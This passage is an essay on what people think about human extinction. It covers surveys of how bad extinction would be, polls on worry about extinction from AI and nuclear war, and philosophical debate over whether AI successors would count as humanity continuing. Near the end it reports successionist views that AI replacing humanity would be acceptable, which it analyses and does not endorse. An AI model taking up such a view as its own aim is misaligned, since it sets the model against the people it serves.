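The Americans in the 2022 survey also rated reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The reasons they found strongest for calling it bad were that all human progress would be lost, that we would fail in our duty to protect future generations, and that the people killed would suffer. Only the suffering comes from the process of going extinct. The loss of progress would matter just as much if humanity ended painlessly.

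This seems to conflict with Schubert and colleagues' experiments, in which about four in five people thought the first 80% of deaths made a bigger difference than the step to extinction. People who cared most about human progress should have chosen the step to extinction, because the survivors of the smaller disaster could continue that progress. The likely explanation is that the list made people think about progress and future generations when they might not have otherwise, much as the reminder did in Schubert and colleagues' experiment.

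The duty to future generations is also ambiguous. If humanity dies out, there will be no future generations to protect, so participants may have meant that we have a duty to make sure future people exist. Or they may have pictured their great-grandchildren dying in a catastrophe, and a person-affecting view could explain much of that concern.

*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a conference poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that some people value humanity's continuation for its own sake. People preferred a humanity of one million people at a time lasting 300,000 years to one of a billion at a time lasting 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness were the same in both cases, so a wish to maximize happiness can't explain the preference. Hanson seems to have been right when he guessed, in his conversation with Callard,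 that people would choose this way.

The poster's hypothesis is that people find more meaning in their own lives when they know humanity will last, a view close to Scheffler's. The psychologists had not yet tested this. Some participants may just have disliked the thought of humanity ending in only 300 years.

### Top priority alone, sixth in a list

In the 2022 survey, 63% of respondents agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. Extinction ranked sixth of eight issues in the 2024 survey, with an average rank of 5.3 (1 being most important), just behind law and order at 5.1. Healthcare and poverty ranked highest, at 2.6 and 2.8, and car crashes ranked lowest, at 6.7.

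The surveys were two years apart, but the form of the question probably explains most of the contrast, because Americans often give several problems the strongest rating when they don't have to choose among them. For *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*, Gracia and Shepard (2026) asked 5,103 adults to rate thirteen national problems without ranking them, and majorities called six "very big".

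People also tend to agree with the statements they are shown in surveys. In a British experiment, YouGov found that 24% agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, but only 17% chose "too little" when the other choices were "too much" and "about the right amount". Subtracting seven points from 63% would still leave a majority, but the effect could be larger for human extinction because most people have thought about it less than about the war in Ukraine.

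Extinction's sixth place is also less definite than it sounds, because it was nearly tied with law and order and people disagreed about its rank more than about that of any other issue. The standard deviation of its ranks, which measures their spread, was 2.7, compared with about 2.3 if participants had ranked it at random. The higher figure means that many people must have ranked extinction at or near the top and many others at or near the bottom.

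The wording of the list may have lowered extinction's rank by a few places. Participants ranked "improving" healthcare and education against "reducing risks" of extinction and car crashes. Reducing a risk may make no visible difference to anyone, so it can sound less valuable than a definite benefit such as a better hospital.

### How likely extinction would have to be

About three quarters of participants in each survey put the chance of extinction at 1% or more, so thinking it very unlikely might explain only some of the low rankings. Coleman and colleagues therefore asked how probable extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. They call this the required likelihood.

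The Americans' median answer was that extinction would have to be 30% likely for preventing it to be the top priority, six times the median estimate of the actual risk. About 71% of the Americans and 64% of the Chinese set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk, so by their own standard preventing extinction should not be the top priority.

Yet 63% of the same Americans had agreed that it should. The two groups are so large that at least 63 of the 185 participants (34%) must have given both answers. Perhaps they took "very highest priority" to mean "very important" when they agreed with the statement, but read it more strictly when they had to name a number. Either way, it would be a mistake to take the 63% literally, and probably the 30% too.

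The Chinese survey is less informative than the American ones. Coleman and colleagues expected lower estimates in China, partly because earlier research had found people in collectivist societies more optimistic about the future. The median estimate was higher, at 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The questions also differed slightly. American respondents estimated the risk over the next 100 years, and Chinese respondents estimated it over the rest of this century.

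The quality of the Chinese sample is a bigger concern. Coleman and colleagues recruited 202 people in China through Lucid, an online survey platform, and excluded 59 of them for failing an attention check, compared with 13 of 198 in the American survey. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias*, a study of American data from Lucid, traced a puzzling result to inattentive and fraudulent participants and concluded that attention checks alone do not fully solve the problem. The Chinese answers look broadly like the American ones, but they come from only 143 people who passed a single check, so they are weak evidence of what people in China think.

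Required likelihoods of 30% and 40% are extraordinarily high if one counts deaths. Suppose somebody thinks that a threat to kill everyone in a city of one million should be society's top priority once its probability reaches 20%. That is 200,000 deaths in expectation. The world has about eight billion people, 8,000 times as many, so a much smaller probability of extinction gives the same expected number of deaths:

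20% × 1 million = 200,000 = 0.0025% × 8 billion.

If only the number of deaths mattered, this person should make extinction the top priority at a chance of 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. Even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should make extinction the top priority at 0.0125%. Counting the loss of future generations would lower both thresholds.

Almost nobody answers like this, but neglecting the number of people killed may not be the only reason. People rarely use such small percentages. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 online survey of 395 Americans, only 4% typed a number between 0% and 1% when asked for the chance of extinction within 100 years. A participant who writes 30% may mean "a really serious chance" without having calculated anything.

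The calculation measures how bad a threat is, but a sensible priority also depends on how much anyone can do about it. There would be no reason to spend money on a 5% risk that no amount of money could reduce, however many people it threatened.

### Two attempts to change priorities

Coleman and colleagues next tried to make people take the scale of extinction into account. In January 2023, they surveyed 1,000 Americans. They first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. They then asked all 1,000 the same question about the death of everyone in the world.

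They adapted this from a fundraising technique called unit asking, in which donors say what they would give to help one person before saying what they would give to help a group. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) had Americans imagine an appeal to buy Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Those who first named a sum for one child offered an average of $90 for the group, compared with $47 from those who did not.

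The city question lowered the median required likelihood of extinction from 20% to 9.5%. The share of people who required a likelihood higher than their own estimate of the risk fell from 75% to 63%. But 9.5% is still 3,800 times the 0.0025% in the example above.

A drop of about half looks more like a single adjustment than like scaling by population. Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, found the same kind of one-off effect in four studies of donations. Unit asking made people give more, but they did not give more to larger groups than to smaller ones. But Moche and colleagues think the technique makes people more sensitive to numbers, so its effect is still disputed.

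Participants then said how they would divide limited resources between reducing extinction risk and each of five other issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The scale ran from −3, strongly favouring the other issue, to +3, strongly favouring extinction risk. The average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

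In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues had about half of 568 Americans spend 10 to 15 minutes learning to compare disasters by expected value. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands, so preparing for it was worth the cost. The participants seem to have learned the calculation, since 85% got at least two of the three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply the method to the questions about extinction.

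People who had the training gave almost the same required likelihood as people who did not (a median of 20% against 22%), and the same priority to extinction (−0.69 against −0.68). But their estimate of the risk fell from a median of 12% to 5%. As a result, the share who required a likelihood above their own estimate rose from 61% to 77%, the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had predicted. People may have learned from the volcano that a small risk can still matter, and so no longer felt they had to give a high estimate to show concern.

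Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be "relatively fixed", but they also mention other explanations, such as participants being unable to transfer the lesson to extinction. The city experiment is weak evidence for fixed priorities. With the city question, the share of people who required more than their own estimate was about 12 percentage points lower. If priorities depended on that comparison, only about 12 people in 100 would have had a clear reason to change theirs. If each of them had moved one point on the seven-point scale, the average would have risen by 0.12, compared with the actual rise of 0.10.

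The experiment is evidence against a large effect. If the same people had each moved by three points, the average would have risen by about 0.37, and a study of 1,000 people would probably have detected that increase. The training experiment was smaller and has the same limitation.

Comparing the two experiments casts more doubt on the idea that people's priorities are fixed. People who received neither the city question nor the training leaned towards extinction prevention in January (0.54) and away from it in March (−0.68). This gap of 1.2 points on the same scale is about twelve times the effect of the city question, and the groups were too large for chance to explain it. Coleman and colleagues do not comment on the gap.

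The order of the questions might explain why the average answer reversed between January and March. In January, participants had just considered a threat that would kill everyone in the world, and the question about resources again mentioned "the entire human population being killed". In March, they had first estimated how likely extinction was, which may have reminded them that it probably won't happen. The experiments also used different people and took place two months apart, so the results don't show which difference mattered. If differences this small can reverse the average answer, people's priorities are not very fixed.

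It also makes the low ranking of extinction less certain. Extinction ranked below most everyday problems in both the March experiment and the 2024 ranking. The January experiment and the answers about funding that Schubert and colleagues collected in 2019 are weak evidence for a higher ranking.

### Why extinction often comes behind healthcare

Insensitivity to scale probably explains much of why the required likelihoods are so high, but it is less clear that it explains the ranking. Even people's own estimates of the risk seem to have little to do with the priority they give it. In the 2018 survey, participants' estimates of the chance of extinction within 100 years had a correlation of only 0.18 with the priority they wanted the government to give it, so differences in the estimates accounted for about 3% of the differences in priority. Careless answers would weaken any correlation, but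 a strong connection should still have been visible. The gap in The Argument's poll of voters also suggests this.

Many people may believe that society should help those who are suffering now before it deals with a disaster that may never happen. This fits the 2024 ranking's top concerns, healthcare and poverty, but fits less well with car crashes coming last, since they kill people every day. Concern for people alive today is also a reason to prevent extinction, because a catastrophe in the next few decades would kill most of them. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths equals 400 million expected deaths. Somebody who ranks extinction low for the sake of the living must assume it is far off or discount it because it is uncertain. The Oregon Research Institute plans to ask about this trade-off, including whether people would act on extinction at the expense of basic needs.

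Another possible reason is that people doubt anything would help. Few are complete fatalists, but more have milder doubts. When Coleman and colleagues asked in the training experiment whether society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century, 67% agreed to some degree, and the other third were neutral or disagreed.

On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in 2024 rated governments' ability to reduce the risk at 5.8, companies' at 4.9, and ordinary citizens' at 3.0. Someone who thinks governments could reduce the risk, but doesn't expect them to, might still prefer that the money go to hospitals.

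The size of the reduction in risk matters a great deal, but Coleman and colleagues did not ask about it. A programme that lowered the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. That would be an excellent use of public money if one believed the figure, but most people cannot judge it, while they know roughly what a new clinic does.

Extinction can rank first when it is the only problem mentioned and sixth when healthcare and poverty are on the same list. The simplest explanation may be that many people have never decided how important preventing extinction is, so they work out a view as they answer and rely heavily on whatever the question brought to mind. After the 2018 survey, 49 of the 395 participants volunteered that they rarely or never think about human extinction, and about 94 called the survey thought-provoking or something similar.

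## Polls on the end of the world and on extinction by AI

Opinion polls reach more people than psychologists' surveys do, and pollsters repeat some questions often enough to detect changes in opinion. But they seldom ask how bad human extinction would be. Most ask whether people expect it or worry about it, and some ask about "the end of the world", which many people don't take to mean extinction.

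### Expecting the world to end

*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports a survey of people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In it, 54% put the chance of "our way of life" ending within 100 years at 50% or more, but only 24% put the chance of humans being wiped out that high. So more than half of the first group must have put the chance of humans being wiped out below 50%.

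Randle and Eckersley also asked how people thought they should respond. Nearly 80% agreed that we need to transform our worldview and way of life. About half agreed that the future looks grim, so people should look after themselves and those they love, and over a third agreed that the world faces a final conflict between good and evil. These shares total well over 100%, so many people agreed with more than one statement. Some may have believed each statement they agreed with, and others may just have agreed with whatever they read.

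Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, looked more closely at what people believe about the end. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 participants in the United States and Canada and developed a questionnaire that measures five things:

- how soon the person expects the end
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
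- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

Nearly a third of the 1,409 American adults in Billet and colleagues' main survey believed that the world would end in their lifetime. The share among all Americans may be different, because the researchers wanted to compare Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people. Jews and Muslims are such small minorities in the United States that a sample with enough of each probably doesn't represent the country.

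Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that evangelicals and Muslims scored high on the belief that God will cause the end of the world, and tended to see it as a necessary step towards something better. Nonreligious people expected neither divine intervention nor a happy outcome, and thought the end was further away than religious people did. Most people in every group agreed that humans will play some part in what happens.

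Each participant then read about one type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They judged how severe it was and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. They may think people can't prevent what God has decided, or shouldn't try to.

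These correlations can't show that a belief about the end of the world causes anyone to support or oppose a policy. But the patterns remained when Billet and colleagues controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

People who thought the end of the world would be good were more willing to tolerate global risks, as one might expect, but they also showed more support for extreme action against those risks, which puzzled the researchers. Perhaps some believers expect to fight on the right side of a final battle and are comfortable with drastic measures in general. A more mundane explanation is that some participants agreed with most of the statements they saw, which would make unrelated answers correlate.

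### An end with people after it

Billet told the broadcaster DW in *American apocalypse* (2026) that people use "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization, the destruction of the planet, or a transformation that sometimes leads to utopia. Of the last three, only the destruction of the planet would probably leave no humans alive.

In traditional Christian and Muslim teaching, the dead rise at the end of the world, God judges them, and at least the righteous live on. On this view, there will be people after the end, possibly more than ever before, so a believer who looks forward to it is not in favour of human extinction. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, an article on religion and climate change, describes a study of mostly young evangelical students in which apocalypse meant a possible renewal rather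 than outright destruction.

Many people expect a religious end of the world, but that does not mean they expect humanity to die out. Torres (2017) cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In a 2012 poll, 83% of Muslims in Afghanistan, 72% in Iraq and 68% in Turkey expected to live to see the Mahdi, a messianic figure who appears before the end of the world.

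Pew Research Center asked Americans whether "we are living in the end times". Among Christians, 47% said yes, and the share ranged from 76% of those in historically Black Protestant churches to 27% of Catholics. Among people with no religious affiliation, 23% said yes. Some of them may hold religious beliefs without belonging to a church, but others probably had climate change or nuclear war in mind, so a yes answer doesn't reliably indicate a religious expectation, even though the phrase comes from the Bible.

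Belief in an afterlife may also change how people react to a prediction of actual extinction. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five studies of people who believe in an immortal soul. In the first two, firm believers resisted an article predicting the end of humanity less than other people did. This fits Scheffler's decision to write mainly for readers who expect no life after death, since people who expect one may rely less on the collective afterlife.

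The other three studies complicate this. When the psychologists made believers think about symbolic immortality, which usually means living on through one's children, work or culture, they became more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end. Perhaps believers also want to be part of something that lasts on earth, but need to be reminded that they do. But people can resist believing a prediction for reasons other than sorrow.

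Some of the people who tell pollsters that the end is near may not believe it. In May 2012, when there was a popular theory that the Mayan calendar predicted the end of the world that December, Ipsos found that one in seven people around the world thought the end was near. The Oxford Uehiro blog's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few people seem to have lost sleep, visited their loved ones or taken out large loans that they would never have to repay. The argument would be stronger if somebody had followed up with those respondents, and even sincere believers might not have been able to borrow much. Still, the respondents seem to have behaved very differently from the religious group in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, whose members turned down money payable after the date they had set for the end.

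### Fear of extinction and fear of nuclear war

Pollsters who ask about "the end of the human race" avoid most of the religious ambiguity, but other details of the question still make a large difference to the answers. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"; 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that YouGov had first asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and either question might have frightened people.

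A few days later, YouGov polled another 1,000 people. It dropped the question about intelligence and asked about the open letter after the extinction questions instead of before them. People could now say that AI was unable to end humanity, and 10% did. YouGov also asked about eight other causes of extinction. Again, 46% were concerned about AI, 18% of them very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The first poll's result evidently didn't depend on its alarming introduction, although two of the changes could have cancelled each other out.

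Whether YouGov named a cause did matter. In the second poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked about the end of the human race in general, and 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about particular causes, 66% said they were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons but had not said they were concerned about extinction in general.

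The mismatch is even larger across all nine causes, with 83% concerned about at least one. At least 40% of the sample must have expressed concern about a specific way humanity could end after not expressing concern about humanity ending.

YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a specific event is more likely than a broader one that includes it. Extinction by nuclear weapons can't be more likely than extinction from any cause. Some people may also have answered based on their dread of nuclear war, which would be horrifying even if half of humanity survived. They could easily say they are "very concerned" that it will end the human race without thinking much about extinction. If this happened often, the 66% mostly measures how people feel about nuclear war.

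The table shows the causes for which YouGov gave figures for both likelihood and concern. The percentages include everyone who answered "somewhat" or "very".

| Possible cause of extinction | Likely | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

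For most causes of extinction, about as many people were concerned about the cause as thought it likely. An act of God was the exception. At least one in five people thought that God might well end the human race but were not concerned about it, which makes sense if they expect to be saved.

Only 31% were concerned about universal infertility, less than half the share for nuclear weapons. Fewer people also thought infertility was likely. Among the causes in the table, concern mostly follows likelihood, and infertility roughly fits that pattern, so the low figure doesn't show that people would hardly mind extinction if nobody died early.

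The figures for aliens suggest that some of this concern is shallow. A quarter of Americans said they were concerned that aliens would wipe out humanity, but presumably fewer worry about it in daily life. "Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to choose when a pollster asks about a possible catastrophe, and one in ten people chose that or "very concerned" for all nine causes.

### Choosing from a list

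The percentages are much lower when people have to choose between causes. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens to choose up to three things most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55%, then climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26% and an asteroid with 22%. AI came fifth with 16%, ahead of a religious apocalypse with 12% and aliens with 2%.

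Respondents could choose only three causes, so choosing one left less room for others. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to choose climate change (56% against 12%) and pandemics (35% against 19%), which left many of them with only one choice. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18% against 12%), but this doesn't mean that they thought it more dangerous.

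The share who name AI is lower still when people can choose only one threat. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, polled 2,444 US adults on 14 April 2023 and estimated that 4% thought AI was the most likely threat to humanity's existence. AI ranked below the other four specific threats on the list.

Pollsters can also let people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. When a 2024 survey asked Britons an open question about threats to humanity's survival, 9% named AI. The result is not directly comparable with the American ones, but it suggests that few people were thinking about AI until someone mentioned it. Open questions miss people who would worry about AI if they remembered it, while questions about AI alone also count people whose worry soon passes. The 9% probably better reflects what people think about unprompted, and the 46% how they would react if extinction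 by AI were in the news every day.

### Worry about AI since 2023

Rethink Priorities also asked in April 2023 how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives, and estimated that 72% worried little or not at all. This was within two weeks of the YouGov polls in which 46% were concerned that AI would end the human race. The results are compatible, because someone who hasn't thought about AI all week may still say they are concerned when a pollster raises the possibility that it will kill everyone.

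In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. In a Rethink Priorities poll that June, nearly six in ten Americans agreed with the statement and about a quarter disagreed.

The most common reason people gave for disagreeing was that other problems were more important. A smaller group didn't believe that AI could cause extinction. Some researchers who study the social effects of AI rejected the statement for a reason similar to the first, arguing that it drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance. Someone could disagree for either reason and still think extinction would be terrible. The statement is also easy to agree with, because it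 calls for "a" global priority without specifying what should rank below it.

The share of Americans concerned that AI will end the human race hardly rose between November 2023 and spring 2026, although AI became far more capable in that time. On 20 November 2023, YouGov found that 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, 43% in total. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for late 2024, from a survey of 1,110 adults. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, the total was 45%.

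Although the total has held steady, liberals and conservatives may have diverged. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar division over AI risks in general, which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called very serious. These divisions are more likely to come from differences in whom people trust, or in how they feel about the companies and politicians who promote AI, than from a new difference in how much they value human survival.

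Polls have given less consistent results on how likely people think extinction by AI is. In an October 2025 Yahoo News survey of 1,770 adults by YouGov, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In The Argument's poll the following spring, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

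The polls' wording probably explains some of this difference. "Destroy humanity" could mean ruining civilization, or making people lazy and dependent. In the Yahoo survey, 63% thought it likely that humans would lose control of AI. "Somewhat likely" is also vague enough to include a one-in-ten chance for some people. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys put the risk of extinction from all causes at 5% over a century, which is hard to reconcile with a majority who think that AI alone will probably destroy humanity.

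Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In the April 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The share would probably be higher still with no time limit.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Around the same time, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Several polls followed.

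Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported on one such poll on 16 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the same day that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Both articles seem to describe the same Politico poll. A person can see a moderate risk without being afraid, so the word "fear" in the Common Dreams headline probably overstates the respondents' answers.

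At the end of the month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% is far above the 45% that YouGov found in the spring. Warnings in the news may have raised concern, but the polls also differed in ways that would have produced a gap anyway.

Quinnipiac's wording is much weaker, since something can potentially threaten human survival without causing the end of the human race. Also, 18% of people in the YouGov poll said they weren't sure, while only about 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer. Leaving out the people who weren't sure raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 55%, which accounts for 10 of the 28 points between the polls. The wording, the warnings and the difference between telephone and online surveys must account for the rest. Nobody seems to have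 asked Quinnipiac's question before September, so it is impossible to say how much of the 73% was new.

Americans who say that AI threatens human survival may be thinking more of people misusing it than of AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

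*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys to see whether Americans' dislike of AI depends on the wording. The wording made some difference. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and only 9% were more excited. Still, negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey. All five comparisons were about AI in general and none used the question about human survival, so we can't tell from them how much of the 73% is due to Quinnipiac's wording.

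Roser describes the 73% as people who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, since people would not usually be concerned about something they thought impossible, but it implies only that they think the risk is above zero.

Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, not panels that anyone can join. As a warning, he cites a poll of an open panel in which one in five American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to a random sample, and only 3% of that age group did so. In August 2025, 6% of respondents under 30 on YouGov's panel, which is also open, chose a zombie apocalypse as one of the most likely causes of extinction.

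Careless answers probably distort the AI results less than this suggests. Someone who picks at random from four levels of concern and "not sure" will choose "very" or "somewhat" concerned 40% of the time. If a tenth of the sample did this and 46% of the rest were concerned, the poll would report 45.4% as concerned.

Nearly all the polls on extinction by AI are American, and there is some reason to think people in other countries would answer differently. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup study that found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Individual AI users were also more worried in YouGov's April 2023 poll, where 63% of people who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of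 people who never used them. In Britain, YouGov also found growing worry about AI's impact in September 2026 (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

### Worry and the wish for survival

If 73% of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, then most Americans presumably want humans to survive, since people don't usually worry about losing something they don't want. This agrees with the two thirds who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction within a century would be bad. But the poll doesn't measure how strongly people want humans to survive. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" might accept a much poorer life to prevent extinction, or might not accept even a minor inconvenience.

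People can interpret the word "concerned" in two ways when a poll asks about extinction. Some report how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is. Others imagine extinction happening and report how much they would mind. A man who thinks the end of humanity would be the greatest possible tragedy, but is certain that AI can't cause it, could therefore answer either "not at all concerned" or "very concerned" when asked about extinction by AI.

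People who aren't worried are even harder to interpret. They may trust engineers, expect God to intervene, or think that AI is mostly hype. The Oregon Research Institute's project starts from the possibility that some people are indifferent to extinction or even welcome it, but a poll about worry groups them with the optimists.

The polls also don't show why people want humanity to survive, and neither does how much people save under the threat of nuclear war. Someone who fears only for their own family will give the same answer as someone who hopes for a million more years of human history.

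Self-interest may be part of the explanation, since younger people are more concerned than older people. In YouGov's second April 2023 poll, 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 29% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people also thought extinction within a decade was more likely (30% against 13%), but the difference in concern was larger. This is what one would expect if people were worrying about themselves, because a 25-year-old might lose about sixty years of life and a 75-year-old about ten. Age should matter less if they were worrying only about humanity's distant future.

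The hint is weak, because older people were just as concerned as younger people about extinction by nuclear weapons, even though it would also shorten their lives by only a few years. They grew up during the Cold War and learned to fear the bomb, while people under 30 grew up with climate change and films about AI. Generations may differ in which threats they learned to fear, regardless of how they feel about humanity's survival.

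The infertility question in the same poll involves no early deaths, but people concerned about infertility may have been thinking of their own hopes for children or grandchildren. A pollster could learn more by asking people over 65 who already have grandchildren how they would feel if humanity quietly died out a century after their deaths.

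## Whether AI successors would count as humanity continuing

Most people who tell pollsters they fear human extinction are probably picturing an empty planet. If AI replaced humanity, there might still be laboratories, power stations and something like conversation, but no people. Whether that would satisfy those who want humanity to continue depends on what they want to preserve.

In June 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he "would prefer the human race to endure". As Torres recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel said the question had many others implicit in it, then answered yes. He added that he wants technology to transform people into immortal beings very different from us. Someone with that hope could hesitate because he is unsure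 what "the human race" covers, even though the hesitation sounds like indifference to human survival.

### Four versions of the wish

Someone who wants humanity to continue may care about the species *Homo sapiens*, about human culture and values, about their descendants, or about there being minds that live well. People today rarely have to choose between these, but some possible futures would preserve only some of them. People might stay much as they are biologically, or gene editing and brain implants might alter them over many generations. Computers might run uploaded minds, which are simulations of human brains detailed enough to have the original person's memories and personality. Or there might be only unrelated AI, systems that do not copy any particular person's brain.

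| What the person wants to continue | Biological humans | Altered humans | Uploaded minds | Unrelated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Yes | Up to a point | No | No |
| Human culture and values | Probably | Probably | Probably | Only if the AI takes them up |
| Descendants | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Only in a loose sense |
| Minds that live well | If their lives are good | If their lives are good | If they are conscious and their lives are good | If it is conscious and its life is good |

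Altered humans are a hard case for people who care about the species. Biologists call it pseudoextinction when a species disappears because its descendants have changed so much that they count as a new one. Each generation could differ so slightly from its parents that nobody noticed, yet after 50,000 years nobody alive could have a child with one of us. This would be a loss to someone who cares about *Homo sapiens*, but not to someone who only cares about having descendants. It would also be hard to say when the species had ended.

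People who agree on the facts of mind uploading can still disagree about whether the person survives it. If a machine scans a woman's brain, destroys it, and runs a simulation that remembers her childhood, some philosophers would say that she has survived and others that she has died and left a copy. The copy might still be a kind of descendant. But if the simulation feels nothing, she has not survived, even if something else has.

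Unrelated AI could preserve human culture in at least two senses. In *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel reports that a researcher from a major AI company told her at a 2025 symposium that it would be okay if humans didn't survive. He reasoned that the AIs had been trained on human text, so the human spirit would live on in some sense. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found similar arguments. Four speakers argued that AI could carry life that began on Earth, and with it a human legacy, beyond the planet. Two pointed out that AI-led missions could leave human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule.

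A time capsule preserves a record of what people valued, which is much less than most people seem to want. In a passage Torres quotes, Scheffler writes that to value something is partly to want it "to be sustained and to persist over time", and his examples include graceful dancing, hilarious jokes and warm family celebrations. A model trained on accounts of weddings has inherited something from us, but it does not sustain the practice of getting married.

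AI successors might give people a reason to continue some of the projects that Scheffler expects them to abandon in the infertility scenario. The historian of Bulgaria in his example could write for AI readers if they were interested in the subject, but cancer research would still eventually have no patients to help.

### Two people who both oppose extinction

Some philosophers define "humanity" so that AI could be part of it, and Torres cites two such definitions. Bostrom takes the word to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life", while Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants, even non-biological ones, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. On Bostrom's definition, an AI that killed everyone and took over the planet would not have caused human extinction, because the AI is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, whether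 humanity had gone extinct would depend on whether the AI counted as our descendant and had that moral status.

These philosophers can still call the killing a terrible catastrophe. But Torres concludes that two people who agree that "we should avoid human extinction" may mean different things by it. One might be working to build the beings that the other fears.

The surveys barely address this ambiguity. Most of Coleman and colleagues' participants probably didn't count an AI as a "human being", though perhaps they would have counted an upload or a person with a brain implant. The 7% who called extinction good could have been hoping for successors, thinking of the animals, or answering at random.

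An AI successor also matters only on some views of why extinction is bad. Equivalence theorists judge extinction only by the harm done as humanity dies out, so a successor doesn't change their judgment. For people with further-loss views, a successor's importance depends on whether it would carry on the particular things they fear losing.

### Page, Sutton and Faggella

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Its best-known story is of a 2015 argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist" for siding with humans over digital minds. The story comes from Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument, not from Page. In Tegmark's telling, Page saw digital life as the natural next step in cosmic evolution and expected a good outcome if people didn't try to stop or enslave it. Truthdig's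 *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* names Page among people who aren't bothered by human extinction, some of whom hope to bring it about. That goes further than Tegmark's account, since one can want digital minds to be free without wanting humans to die out.

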